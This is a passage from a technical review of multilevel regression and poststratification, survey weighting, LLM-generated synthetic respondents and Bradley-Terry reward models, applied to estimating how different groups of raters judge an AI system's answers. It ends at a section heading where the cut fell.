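With 20 people per cell, the interactions make almost no difference. The shrinkage weight on a cell's departure from the additive prediction is 12 / (12 + 125), or about 0.09, so such departures barely affect the estimates. With 200 people per cell, the weight rises to 0.49 and the interactions reduce the error by about a quarter. If no cell truly departed from the additive prediction, including interactions would raise the typical error only from 3.6 to 3.7 points at 20 people per cell.

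A developer with 20 people per cell may report 60 separate estimates, but these are almost entirely sums of age, region and setting effects. If the additive prediction for a cell is 50 percent and 14 of its 20 people approve, the model's estimate is about 52 percent. If a group's norms in one setting differ from what its age and region would suggest, the estimates will barely show the difference until the developer recruits more of its members.

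Some interactions survive shrinkage in large surveys. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-level Models Using the Survey-Weighted Pseudo-Posterior* (2025) analyzes depression in the U.S. National Survey on Drug Use and Health, using a prior that ties the size of interactions to the size of the corresponding main effects. The prior pulled most of the higher-order effects toward zero, but some two-way and three-way interactions that a model with only main effects would have missed were still noticeable.

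The variance of an attribute's effects is hard to estimate when the attribute has only a few categories. The Stan guide describes this as infeasible with two categories, so for sex it recommends a single coefficient that is added for one category and subtracted for the other. The running example has only three settings, so the prior for σ_S will matter, even though 400 people judged each setting.

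### Predictors for groups and order among categories

The distributions above pull each regional effect toward zero, which treats the regions as interchangeable apart from their data. A *group-level predictor* changes the value toward which the model pulls. If z is the share of a region's residents who live in cities, the developer can write

$$\alpha^{R}_{r} \sim N(\gamma z_r, \sigma_R^2)$$

The coefficient γ measures how approval changes with urbanization. This is the Fay–Herriot regression applied to one attribute instead of to whole cells. It is most useful for attributes with many categories, because fifty-one states or ninety countries are enough to estimate γ, but five regions hardly are.

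Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, used such predictors for American states. They centered each state's effect on a regional effect, the state's 2004 Democratic vote share and its percentage of Mormons and Evangelicals. Their main interest, however, was in categories that have an order, such as age bands. The usual model ignores the order, so if the oldest band has few respondents, it pulls their estimate toward the average of all ages. A *random-walk prior* pulls it toward the neighboring band instead:

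$$\alpha^{A}_{j} \sim N(\alpha^{A}_{j-1}, \sigma_A^2)$$

An *autoregressive prior* is a weaker version that multiplies the neighbor's effect by a coefficient estimated from the data.

Gao and colleagues compared the priors on simulated surveys with 51 states, 12 age bands and 4 income levels, or 2,448 cells. They varied the expected share of respondents aged 61 to 80 from 5 to 82 percent, where 33 percent would have been representative, and simulated 200 surveys for each condition. With 100 respondents and too many older people, the random walk prior reduced the bias for middle-aged people by nearly 10 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents, it reduced the bias by a few points for most of the age bands that were over- or underrepresented. The improvement was less consistent when samples of 100 contained very few older people.

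These simulations favored the structured priors somewhat, because approval always changed smoothly with age. If norms shift abruptly at some age, such as when people start work, pulling the estimates for neighboring age bands together will blur the change. A second simulation suggests that structured priors do little harm when the assumed structure is absent. When the true values had no spatial pattern, a prior that linked neighboring areas of Massachusetts gave nearly the same estimates as the usual prior.

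Gao and colleagues saw no significant difference between the priors when they used 3 or 6 age bands, but a clear difference when they used 12. A random walk would therefore probably change little for the running example's four bands, but it would make a finer division less risky. Twelve bands would give 180 cells with fewer than 7 people each, but the estimate for each band could use data from neighboring bands. Gao and colleagues leave the best number of bands open.

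### Checking for missing interactions

Ghitza and Gelman check whether a simple model leaves out something important by looking at the variation between cells that the rest of the model does not explain. In the running example, a developer could fit the main effects and a separate effect for each of the 60 cells. If the variance of those cell effects is large, some interaction is probably missing. The developer can then add the age-by-setting terms and see whether that variance falls.

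This check needs more data than the fit itself. With 20 people per cell and a true residual variance of 12, a simple estimate of that variance would vary by about 27 from one survey to the next, so a result near zero would be little evidence that the true variance is small. With 200 people per cell, the estimate would vary by about 5, and the developer could usually detect the missing interactions. Alternatively, the developer can compare how well models with and without an interaction predict answers they were not fitted to, which measures the interaction's benefit more directly.

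### From cell estimates to population estimates

*Poststratification* is the second step of MRP. For any population S made up of whole cells,

$$\hat\theta_S = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} N_j \hat\theta_j}{\sum_{j \in S} N_j}$$

Here N_j is the number of people in cell j in the population, not in the survey. Suppose there are two cells, people under 35 and people aged 35 or over, with estimated approval of 57 and 40 percent respectively. Their unweighted average is 48.5 percent, but if 80 percent of the population is under 35, the weighted average is 0.8 × 57 + 0.2 × 40 = 53.6 percent.

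By changing S, a developer can use the same cell estimates to report approval for one age band, one region or everyone, without refitting the model. Gao and colleagues point out that the model can use finer cells than the final estimates do. The partition used for fitting therefore need not determine the partition used for behavior. A developer can fit 60 cells to represent the population accurately and still give the assistant one rule for each of the three settings.

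### Why nonresponse calls for finer cells

Poststratification corrects a sample that contains the wrong mix of cells, but it assumes that everyone within a cell was equally likely to take part. Kennedy and Gelman describe this in *Know your population and know your model* as an assumption that, after adjustment, unobserved people are like the observed ones.

Suppose 30 percent of the people in one cell are graduates, but graduates make up 70 percent of its raters because they sign up more often. If 65 percent of graduates and 45 percent of the others approve of the blunt answer, true approval in the cell is 51 percent, but approval among its raters is 59 percent. If the developer knows the population share of each part, splitting the cell by education will remove this 8-point difference, which would remain if the developer only recruited more raters in the same way.

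This is a reason to divide the data more finely even when nobody wants a separate rule for graduates. Gelman (2007) advises including every variable that has an important effect on who takes part and may also predict the answer. The number of cells can then exceed the number of respondents, which causes problems for classical methods. Analysts using simple poststratification usually merge cells or match only the total for each attribute. Partial pooling lets them keep the fine cells.

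Pooling also weakens the correction. Gelman shows that when a model pulls all cells toward one average, the weight of each respondent in cell j is approximately

$$w_j \approx \omega_j \, \frac{N_j/N}{n_j/n} + (1-\omega_j)$$

The fraction is the usual poststratification weight, the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A cell with 10 percent of the population but only 24 of 1,200 respondents has a full weight of 5. When τ is 8 points, ω for that cell is 0.38 and the weight is about 2.5. The model removes more than half of the correction because 24 people are too few to justify all of it. Good predictors reduce this loss because the model then pulls the cell toward an estimate that already reflects its age, region and setting.

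The value of ω depends on how much a particular answer varies between cells, so the best weights differ from one question to the next. This is inconvenient for developers who want to give each rater one fixed weight for every prompt. A rater from an underrepresented cell may need a weight near 5 on questions where the cells differ widely and near 1 where they hardly differ.

Dividing people by recorded attributes, however finely, does not help when participation depends on something the developer did not record. People who volunteer to judge chatbot answers may like chatbots more than other people of the same age, region and schooling do. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for samples not drawn at random, describes an extension of MRP whose regression uses each cell's estimated probability of inclusion in the sample. This extension helps with differences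 in participation between cells but not within them.

*A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) goes further by combining surveys with aggregate data and correcting for selection. Turnout is a favorable case because officials count the votes, which provides a total to correct survey estimates against. A developer has no comparable count of how many people find a blunt answer appropriate to use in correcting the raters.

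### When the joint counts are unknown

The formula requires N_j for every cell, and therefore the joint distribution of all the attributes. *Bounding MrP* (2026) explains that estimates for a state or town require this distribution within that state or town. Official sources often publish only the *margins*, such as the number of people in each age band and at each level of education. The margins don't determine how many people share a given combination of attributes. If half of a population is under 35 and 30 percent are graduates, young graduates could make up anything from 0 to 30 percent of the population.

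How much it matters that joint counts are missing depends on the interactions between attributes. If half the population is young and 30 percent have degrees, but the overlap is unknown, there are two cases to compare. When young graduates approve at 70 percent and everyone else at 50 percent, the population average can be anywhere between 50 and 56 percent. When youth and a degree each add 10 percentage points to a base of 50 percent, the average is 50 + 5 + 3 = 58 percent whatever the overlap. The margins are therefore enough when effects are additive in percentage points, but only approximately enough when they are additive on the logit scale. Developers need joint counts most when they have found interactions, which is also when a fine partition is most useful.

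When the population's joint distribution is unavailable but its margins are known, analysts usually turn to *raking*. They scale a table of sample cell counts to match the population's age margin, then scale the result to match the education margin, and repeat until the table matches both. In *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Using Margins of Poststratifiers*, Pitts, Yomogida and colleagues adapted this to a survey of 504 people with HIV in New York City, because that population's joint distribution is not public for confidentiality reasons. They warn that treating raked counts as true makes the intervals too narrow. In two of the three methods they propose, they model the sample counts, draw 1,000 plausible tables from the model and rake each one. They then combine these tables with draws of the cell estimates, so that the final interval reflects uncertainty about both the population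 counts and the estimates.

Weights are even harder to find for attributes of the setting. A census records how many people over 55 live in a region but not how often they ask an assistant for its opinion on a draft at work, and a company may have logs of what people ask but not know their ages. The developer can then estimate approval in each cell reasonably well but still has to guess the cell's weight.

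### Which population should the weights describe?

Even with perfect counts, researchers must still choose a target population. For an AI system, the options include its users, the citizens of a country, and everyone its behavior affects.

The choice of target population can reverse a result even when the cell estimates stay the same. In a hypothetical example, 57 percent of people under 35 and 40 percent of older people approve of a blunt answer. If 80 percent of users are under 35, 53.6 percent of users approve. If only 30 percent of adult citizens are under 35, approval among citizens is 45.1 percent, short of a majority.

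*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted its survey of 1,999 people who use AI assistants to represent users. Matching the sample to the general adult population, as is usual, would have shifted the weights toward the demographic profile of people who don't use AI and added bias. The industry weights combined each sector's share of employment with its rate of AI adoption. Weighting to users is clearly right for a survey that sets out to describe them, but it does not follow that users should set the standard for an assistant's behavior. Using their views as the standard is partly circular, because people who dislike how an assistant behaves may stop using it, and their views then count for less.

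*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) makes the opposite choice, replacing whatever raters are available with panels or weights meant to represent the broader public. Sortition is selection by lot, as for a jury, though here it is constrained by quotas. The paper acknowledges that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values and may miss important viewpoints. The approach has a better claim to legitimacy when an assistant's behavior affects public life than when the question is a matter of taste between the assistant and its user.

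An assistant's behavior can affect people who are neither its users nor citizens of the same country. For example, a colleague has to read the blunt reply that an assistant drafts for a user. No census lists such people, so a developer who wants to count them must decide who they are and estimate their shares. Which of the three populations is most suitable may also depend on the setting, such as users for private advice on a draft and a wider public for posts in a public forum. The developer can use statistics to measure how much the answer depends on the choice of population, but not to make that choice.

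### Equal weights and the number of cells

If a developer gives every cell the same weight, the result depends on where the cell boundaries lie. If approval is 80 percent in one group and 20 percent in another, the equal-weight average is 50 percent. Splitting the first group into two that both approve at 80 percent raises the average to (80 + 80 + 20) / 3 = 60 percent, and splitting it into four raises it to 68 percent. Population weights avoid this problem because the parts of a divided group share its original weight.

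The running example already has this problem. Two of its four age bands are under 35, so equal weighting gives people under 35 half of the influence, even if they are only 30 percent of the population.

A recent result nevertheless favors equal weights. In *Demographic Pluralism* (September 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues estimated national distributions of opinion without using any survey answers. For each question and country, a language model chose relevant attributes in addition to age and gender. The researchers crossed these attributes and had a model remove implausible combinations, which left a median of 16 groups. A model then wrote a persona and several viewpoints for each group and predicted how someone with each viewpoint would answer. The researchers averaged the predictions within each group and combined the groups in three ways.

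They tested four models on 28,763 question–country pairs. The scores below are Jensen–Shannon distances from the real survey distributions, where 0 means identical and about 0.83 means no overlap. The last column shows an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, which averages models trained on texts from different communities.

| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights | Modular Pluralism |
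|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 | 0.3292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 | 0.3366 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 | 0.3551 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 | 0.3369 |

Equal weighting did best for all four models, but it beat population weights by at most 0.008, while all three weightings beat Modular Pluralism by at least 0.04. Inverse weighting also did well, but this adds little evidence because its weights are nearly equal with this many groups. Each group's weight is proportional to 1 minus its population share, so in a Belgian example with 29 groups, the weights range from 3.2 to 3.6 percent, compared with 3.4 percent under equal weighting.

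In the same example, people aged 65 and over get about 24 percent of the weight when groups are weighted by population. They make up 13 of the 29 groups, so weighting the groups equally raises their share to 45 percent. Equal weighting also increases the smallest group's influence about 220-fold.

Wu and colleagues attribute the result to errors in the simulated groups. They found that groups with larger weights tended to have larger errors, so population weighting gave more influence to worse predictions. The evidence for this is thin, because the rank correlation between weight and error ranged from only −0.006 to 0.137 across sets of countries and questions. The researchers also measured each group's error against the opinions of the whole country instead of the group's own, so a simulated group that perfectly matched its real counterpart would count as inaccurate if that group disagreed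 with the rest of the country.

Two other explanations are at least as plausible. The population weights were rough, because the researchers multiplied the margins together as if the attributes were independent. Equal weighting also spreads the weight more evenly across groups, which cancels more of the random error in their predictions. In the Belgian example, population weighting puts so much weight on the largest groups that it averages out independent errors only about as well as 16 equally weighted groups would. Wu and colleagues do not claim that equal weighting is right in general, and they say the cause of the larger errors is unknown.

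A developer with real respondents can handle noisy cells better with partial pooling than by adjusting the weights. Partial pooling reduces the error in each cell's estimate before averaging, so the weights can describe the population. Using the weights to compensate for poor estimates confuses how well the developer knows a group's opinion with how much that opinion should count.

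## Estimating cells with few or no respondents

A fine enough partition always contains cells with no respondents. Adding sex and education to the running example leaves fewer than two people per cell on average. An empty cell has no direct estimate to shrink, so the developer has to predict its value from the other cells or use outside information, such as an earlier survey or answers from *synthetic respondents*, which are language models asked to respond as a described person.

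In *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, Simmons and Hare (2023) suggested using language models instead of MRP or alongside it for such sparse cells. Kim found no earlier study comparing synthetic respondents with the small-area methods they would replace, and ran one in 2026.

### Ten estimators on one Korean survey

Kim divided 8,675 people from the 2024 wave of the Korea Media Panel Survey into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands. The questions ask whether people use services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid subscriptions, and the main results cover the six questions that appeared in every wave from 2023 to 2025. Kim drew 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 people from the full sample, used them to estimate the usage rate in each cell, and measured how far the estimates were from the full sample's rates. Each figure below averages 200 draws.

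Kim registered the methods, the measures and the rule for declaring a winner before running the comparison. This makes it harder to pick flattering results, though Kim had already analyzed the same data for an earlier study and had run a pilot with 100 respondents. Six of the ten methods used only the sample drawn: direct estimation, raking, a regression on age and sex, MRP, shrinkage toward one shared average, and the overall average. Of the other four, two used the 2023 wave and two used a panel of synthetic respondents.

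| Average error in points, all cells observed | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 13.00 | 12.21 | 11.73 | 11.44 | 11.30 |
| Direct estimation | 13.04 | 10.89 | 8.67 | 6.54 | 4.71 |
| Shrinkage toward a shared average | 10.21 | 7.52 | 5.53 | 4.19 | 3.30 |
| MRP | 8.76 | 6.48 | 4.93 | 3.79 | 3.02 |
| Synthetic panel, corrected | 8.66 | 7.98 | 7.41 | 6.97 | 6.76 |
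| 2023 survey, unchanged | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

MRP had the lowest error of the six methods at every sample size. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would catch up somewhere between 200 and 400 respondents, but its error was still 1.69 points higher at 800. According to a curve Kim fitted to the direct estimates, MRP with 100 respondents was about as accurate as direct estimation with 384. The ratio stayed near four at larger sample sizes, but it is a rough estimate because the curve was fitted to five averages.

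Some estimates were much worse than the averages. Even with 800 respondents, the largest error in any cell was 19.5 points under MRP and 27.1 points under direct estimation.

The 2023 survey looks like the best source for small samples mostly because it had 9,699 respondents. When Kim drew only 800 people from it, the error rose to 5.63 points, compared with 3.02 for MRP on 800 people from the current year. The six questions also favor the 2023 survey because they leave out generative AI and short videos, which that wave did not ask about. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, report that use of generative AI rose from 13.7 to 31.6 percent between the 2024 and 2025 waves, and use of short videos from 69.6 to 86.5 percent, so the previous year's answers would have been a poor guide on these topics.

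### Why more data made the intervals worse

Across the eight questions in the 2024 wave, Kim's 95 percent MRP intervals contained the true value 85.8 percent of the time with 50 respondents and only 81.9 percent with 800.

The likely reason is that the model was too simple, with effects for sex and age band but no interaction between them. If women in their twenties use a service more than those two effects together predict, the estimate for their cell stays too low even as more people answer and the interval around it narrows. If an estimate is off by a fixed 2 points and its standard error is 6 points, a 95 percent interval contains the true value about 94 percent of the time. This falls to 83 percent at a standard error of 2 points, and to 48 percent at 1 point.

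The other partial-pooling method, shrinkage toward a shared average, supports this explanation. Its estimate for each cell moves toward that cell's own result as respondents accumulate, so its errors can vanish, and its coverage improved with more data. A mismatch in weighting was a second source of fixed error. Kim fitted MRP to unweighted counts but scored it against weighted rates, which differed from the unweighted rates by about 2 points on average. Kim does not claim to have separated the causes. Coverage was worst, at 68 percent, in the quarter of cells with usage rates closest to 0 or 100 percent.

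Change over time has the same effect. When Kim fitted the model to 2024 data and scored it against 2025 data, coverage fell from about 69 percent to 52 percent as the number of respondents rose from 50 to 800.

An interval just above 60 percent therefore gives a developer with a threshold less assurance than it seems to, particularly in a large survey. Adding a term for each cell, as in the full model of the previous section, would let the estimates follow the data as more responses come in.

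### Three ways to use outside information

Kim used the synthetic panel from the earlier study with Cho. Kim and Cho had selected about 8,000 invented people from a public dataset, each with a sex, age, occupation, region and short life story. They then had two language models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE, answer the survey as each person. Across all eight questions, the cell rates were off by an average of 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. Gemini understated streaming video use among people in their sixties by 64 points.

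Generating more answers would not have helped. When Kim and Cho varied the maximum number of invented people per cell from 150 to 600, the overall error changed by at most 0.2 points. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that repeated generation reduces only the random variation between runs. The remaining problem is how to use estimates that are precise but inaccurate.

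Suppose nobody aged 55 or over in one region judged the blunt answer in a public forum. A language model estimates that 70 percent of people in this cell would approve of it. In cells that do have respondents, the model's estimates are 15 points too high on average.

**As a fixed prior for each cell.** The developer treats the outside figure s as if it came from κ imaginary respondents and adds the real ones:

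$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{n_j y_j + \kappa s_j}{n_j + \kappa}$$

Here n is the number of real respondents in cell j and y is the share of them who approve. With κ = 20, 20 real respondents and 50 percent approval, the estimate is (10 + 14) / 40 = 60 percent. This is partial pooling again, with s in place of the overall average. But if the cell is empty, n is zero, κ cancels, and the estimate is exactly s. In the other 59 cells, the language model overestimates approval by 15 points, but the estimate for the empty cell is still 70 percent. More data from other cells can change κ, and therefore the width of the interval, but not the estimate for the empty cell.

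The problem comes from fixing a separate prior mean for each cell. If the model instead estimates the mean from all the cells together, as in MRP, the prior improves as other cells gain respondents.

The developer can **correct the outside figures for bias** by comparing them with real answers in the observed cells, estimating the bias, and subtracting it in every cell. In the example, the estimate for the empty cell becomes 55 percent. Kim let the bias vary linearly with age. If b is the source's bias in a cell, r the part of it that the correction misses, and v the variance of the estimated correction, the expected squared error changes from b² to r² + v. The correction therefore helps only when it reduces the squared bias by more than the variance it adds. The correction applies only to the estimate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that the generated answers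 themselves remain biased, which matters if a researcher uses them for something else.

**As a predictor inside the multilevel model.** Kim added one term to MRP:

$$\text{logit}(\theta_j) = \beta_0 + \beta\,\text{sex}_j + \alpha_{\text{age}(j)} + \gamma\,(s_j - \bar s)$$

Here s is the outside figure on the logit scale, and the observed cells determine γ. If cells with higher synthetic rates also have higher real rates, γ is positive, and the empty cell's estimate rises or falls with its synthetic rate. If the synthetic rates don't help predict the real ones, γ stays near zero and the model is close to ordinary MRP. A source that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because subtracting the average s̄ removes the excess.

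### What happened to the held-out cells

To test these approaches, Kim removed each of the 14 cells in turn and predicted its usage rates from a sample of the others.

| Average error in points, target cell removed | 50 people | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| MRP with ordered ages and an interaction (exploratory) | 9.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
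| Synthetic panel as fixed prior, EXAONE | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Synthetic panel as correction, EXAONE | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Synthetic panel as correction, Gemini | 10.1 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Synthetic panel as predictor, EXAONE (exploratory) | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Synthetic panel as predictor, Gemini (exploratory) | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 2023 survey as fixed prior | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The fixed priors performed as expected from the algebra. The synthetic prior was worse than the overall average at every sample size, and the 2023 survey did well as a fixed prior only because it was already accurate.

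Correction reduced the EXAONE panel's error by nearly five points even with 50 respondents, because the panel was so biased. The 2023 survey had little bias to remove, and correction raised its error from 3.67 to 5.60 points with 100 respondents and lowered it only slightly, to 3.27, with 800.

Kim's central prediction, that the synthetic panel would beat the two partial-pooling methods on held-out cells, mostly failed. Of the 40 registered comparisons, 10 favored the panel, 22 favored partial pooling and 8 were undecided. The corrected panel easily beat shrinkage toward a shared average, which gives every empty cell the same estimate. It beat MRP on average only with 50 respondents, and not consistently enough to meet the registered rule.

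The predictor gave the best results of any method that used the synthetic panel. With Gemini's figures, it beat MRP at every sample size, by 2.75 points at 50 respondents and 0.93 at 800. The predictor also reversed the ranking of the two language models, since Gemini's panel had been the worse one after correction. Kim's explanation is that the predictor uses the pattern of differences between cells and lets the data rescale it, so wrong levels matter less.

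These results are encouraging but exploratory, because Kim designed the predictor after seeing the registered results. On held-out cells, the version with EXAONE's figures was no more accurate than MRP with ordered age bands and an interaction, which used no synthetic answers. Still, a developer risks little by trying the method, since in Kim's simulations an uninformative source raised the error by at most about 0.3 points with 100 or fewer respondents.

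A developer who cares most about the worst-served group might rank the methods differently. With small samples, the fixed synthetic prior had the highest average error, but its largest error in any cell was 42.4 points, compared with 49.5 for MRP. The prior doesn't change with the data, so it can't extrapolate wildly from a small sample. It can still be far off, though, because the data wouldn't correct a prior that started out 60 points wrong.

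### Teenagers who were all nineteen

Two of the 14 cells had a simpler problem. The survey's youngest band runs from 10 to 19, but the dataset of invented people contains nobody under 19. Every synthetic person in that band was therefore 19, compared with only 15.5 percent of the real respondents.

EXAONE's figures for the band differed by an average of 7.5 points from the answers of real nineteen-year-olds, and by 12.9 points from those of respondents aged 18 and under. There were only 75 nineteen-year-olds, so the finding about which gap is larger is more reliable than the size of either gap. The figures described a different group from the one the cell stood for, and no weighting of the invented people could add the missing ages.

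Without the two teenage cells, the corrected panel's lead over MRP at 50 respondents grew from 1.56 to 2.50 points, enough to meet Kim's rule. Its lead over the version of MRP with ordered ages and an interaction was only 1.03 points, which did not meet the rule. An apparent advantage for synthetic respondents can therefore depend on how good the competing model is. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by comparing the partition with the persona dataset's documentation before generating any answers.

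### When other cells are a good guide

MRP did well on Kim's held-out cells partly because age predicts media use so strongly. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, show how much MRP's accuracy depends on having such a predictor. They took 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 Americans, treated those respondents as the population, and drew 200 samples of 1,500 for each question. In samples of that size, about half the states have fewer than 20 respondents, much like the cells in the running example.

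The average correlation between MRP's state estimates and the true values ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56. It averaged 0.81 for questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, and 0.51 for the others. Most of the variation depended on how well facts about the states, such as their presidential vote, predicted opinion, and on how much opinion differed between states. How well individual attributes such as age and education predicted opinion mattered little.

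Because the two conditions tend to occur together, Buttice and Highton separated them in simulations. The average correlations were as follows.

| | States differ little | States differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state-level predictors | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Strong state-level predictors | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Errors can be small even when the correlation is low. On the simulated question, which divided the population evenly, the between-state standard deviation was about 2 points in the left column and 10 in the right, so the average error was about 2 points in the top left corner and about 4 in the bottom right. The estimates in the top left corner might be good enough for a developer who wants to know whether approval exceeds 60 percent, but they would show almost nothing about which cells are more permissive than others.

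Buttice and Highton's coverage results resemble Kim's. Their 90 percent intervals contained the true value 79 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, where the estimates tracked the true values best, and 91 percent of the time in the bottom left.

Their findings set off a debate on Andrew Gelman's blog. Jeff Lax, who had published some of the optimistic earlier results with Justin Phillips, objected that the "true" values were themselves noisy, since even a survey of 25,000 has few respondents in small states. He argued that counting this noise as error made MRP look worse and more erratic than it was. Buttice and Highton replied that considerable variation would remain even after adjusting for the noise. Both sides agreed that a researcher with one ordinary survey cannot tell how well MRP has done. Lax's objection also applies to Kim's study, where the smallest cell had fewer than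 250 people in the full sample. Direct estimates reproduce some of the random error in the sample they come from, while pooled estimates smooth it out, so Kim's figures probably understate MRP's advantage.

### Passing synthetic respondents through MRP

Some researchers have combined the two approaches by running synthetic answers through MRP as though they came from people. Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, tried this in 2026 with a political and consumer survey of 996 Americans. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating each participant from a demographic description roughly tripled the error compared with asking the language model for the overall distribution of answers. Asking each simulated person for a probability distribution instead of one answer cut the error by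 35 to 48 percent, but MRP did not reduce the remaining error.

Prolific has a commercial interest in human respondents, but the failure of MRP is what one would expect. Partial pooling reduces errors that come from having few respondents, and a language model can supply as many as anyone wants. Poststratification corrects the shares of the cells. If s_j is the synthetic figure for cell j and θ_j the true one, the error in the total is

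$$\sum_j w_j\,(s_j - \theta_j)$$

Even perfect weights do not change the differences in brackets. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes a similar point about joint distributions: matching the shares of sex, age and province exactly does not ensure that a language model combines those attributes as real people do.

Such differences can also cancel in the total. Morris and Leff (2026) recall in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that synthetic samples had come within four points of national results on familiar political questions but had many errors for subgroups. In a related comparison that FlowingData summarizes, the average error was about 8 points for core demographic groups and reached 30 for Pacific Islanders. Part of that 30 may be sampling error in the human figure, since an ordinary American sample includes few Pacific Islanders. Verasight,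 which published both comparisons, sells human surveys.

MRP is more useful when the language model describes real people instead of inventing them. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) had a language model read social media accounts from before the 2020 American election and record each user's likely demographics and vote. They then used MRP to estimate opinion from the labeled accounts. MRP can address this kind of problem because the sample is unrepresentative but the opinions belong to real people.

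### Language models trained on subgroup answers

The synthetic respondents described so far came from language models not trained for the task. Suh and colleagues used the SubPOP data to train four models to predict how answers are distributed within each of 22 American groups.

Suh and colleagues measured success by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far along the ordered options, to turn one distribution into another. On questions the models had not seen, assigning every option the same probability gave a distance of 0.178, and two samples of people from the same group were 0.031 apart. Training reduced the distance from 0.173 to 0.106 for the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, and from 0.138 to 0.094 for the largest, Llama-3-70B. They report reductions of 32 to 46 percent across models, although the distances in their main results give reductions of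 32 to 40 percent. The gains were similar on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

The models also improved on groups they had not trained on. None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, yet training closed about 45 percent of the gap between the untrained Llama-2-7B and the human benchmark for four age groups. For the groups in the training data, it closed 47 percent. For people aged 65 and over, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115. The untrained model's predictions hardly differed by level of education, while the trained model reproduced the human pattern, in which groups further apart in schooling disagree more.

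People over 65 were "unseen" only in the sense that their age label was new. They had contributed to the training data as members of other groups, such as Republicans or graduates. More than half of the gap remained. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would bring one of the models to 0.07, still more than twice the human benchmark.

Suh and colleagues did not compare their models with MRP, and their distances cannot be converted into Kim's percentage points. MRP can estimate cells in which nobody answered a question, as long as some people in other cells did. A trained language model can make a prediction even for a question that nobody has answered. A developer could combine the two methods by using the model's predictions as the extra predictor in MRP, but neither study tested this.

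### From media use to judgments of AI behavior

Kim's algebra applies to any yes-or-no judgment. A fixed prior for a cell with no raters will remain as the developer set it, and intervals from a model that is too simple will become less reliable as data accumulate. But Kim regards the numerical results as specific to this dataset, including the sample sizes at which one method begins to outperform another.

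One reason is that media use varies unusually widely with age. The overall average missed Kim's cells by about 11 points, which implies a standard deviation between cells of about 14 points if the true rates follow a bell curve. The running example assumes a standard deviation of 8 points. Buttice and Highton's questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cells imply a standard deviation between states of roughly 8 points, and their other questions imply about 5. If judgments of blunt answers vary that little, MRP's estimates may have smaller errors than in Kim's study but still be a poor guide to which groups differ.

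Judgments are also harder to simulate than reports of behavior. Kim and Cho included some attitude scales, such as one measuring how useful people expect new technology to be. The language models came fairly close to the average scores, but Gemini's scores were 71 percent as spread out as those of real people, and EXAONE's were 85 percent. The models therefore understate how much people disagree, which is a serious defect for a developer who wants to match the distribution of judgments.

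Small changes in a question's wording can matter more than any choice of estimator. The Korean survey called short videos by a term that suggests subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, the share of Gemini's simulated respondents who said they watched short videos rose from 32 to 77 percent. They did not test both wordings on real people, whose answers might also have changed. Whether an answer counts as blunt or rude depends on its exact words, so synthetic judgments of bluntness or rudeness may be at least as sensitive to wording.

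Kim removed only one cell at a time, so the other sex in the same age band was always present, and no cell included a setting. A developer who has no raters from a region or a religious community faces a harder problem, because the effect of that attribute is unknown. SubPOP is closer in subject because it covers opinions, but these are about public issues, not how an assistant should behave. Until someone repeats Kim's test on judgments about assistant behavior, even a few dozen raters from the missing group would be a valuable check on any prediction about that group.

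## Partial pooling in reward models

Developers usually train reward models on raters' choices between two answers to the same request. The partition determines which raters share a reward function. A developer can fit one function for everyone, one for each group or one for each rater, and several recent methods fall in between.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns a reward r(x, y) to answer y to request x, and the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

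$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the inverse logit. If 57 percent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a diplomatic one, the blunt answer's reward is higher by log(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28. Training searches for the reward function that makes the raters' choices most probable.

The reward is often a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the request and the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that fitting such a reward is a logistic regression on the difference in features between the two answers being compared. MRP uses the same kind of regression, with attributes of people as the predictors.

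Comparisons show only differences in reward. If a developer adds 5 to the reward of every answer, the predicted choices stay the same. This is a problem for methods that compare the rewards of different groups.

### One reward for everyone, for each group or for each rater

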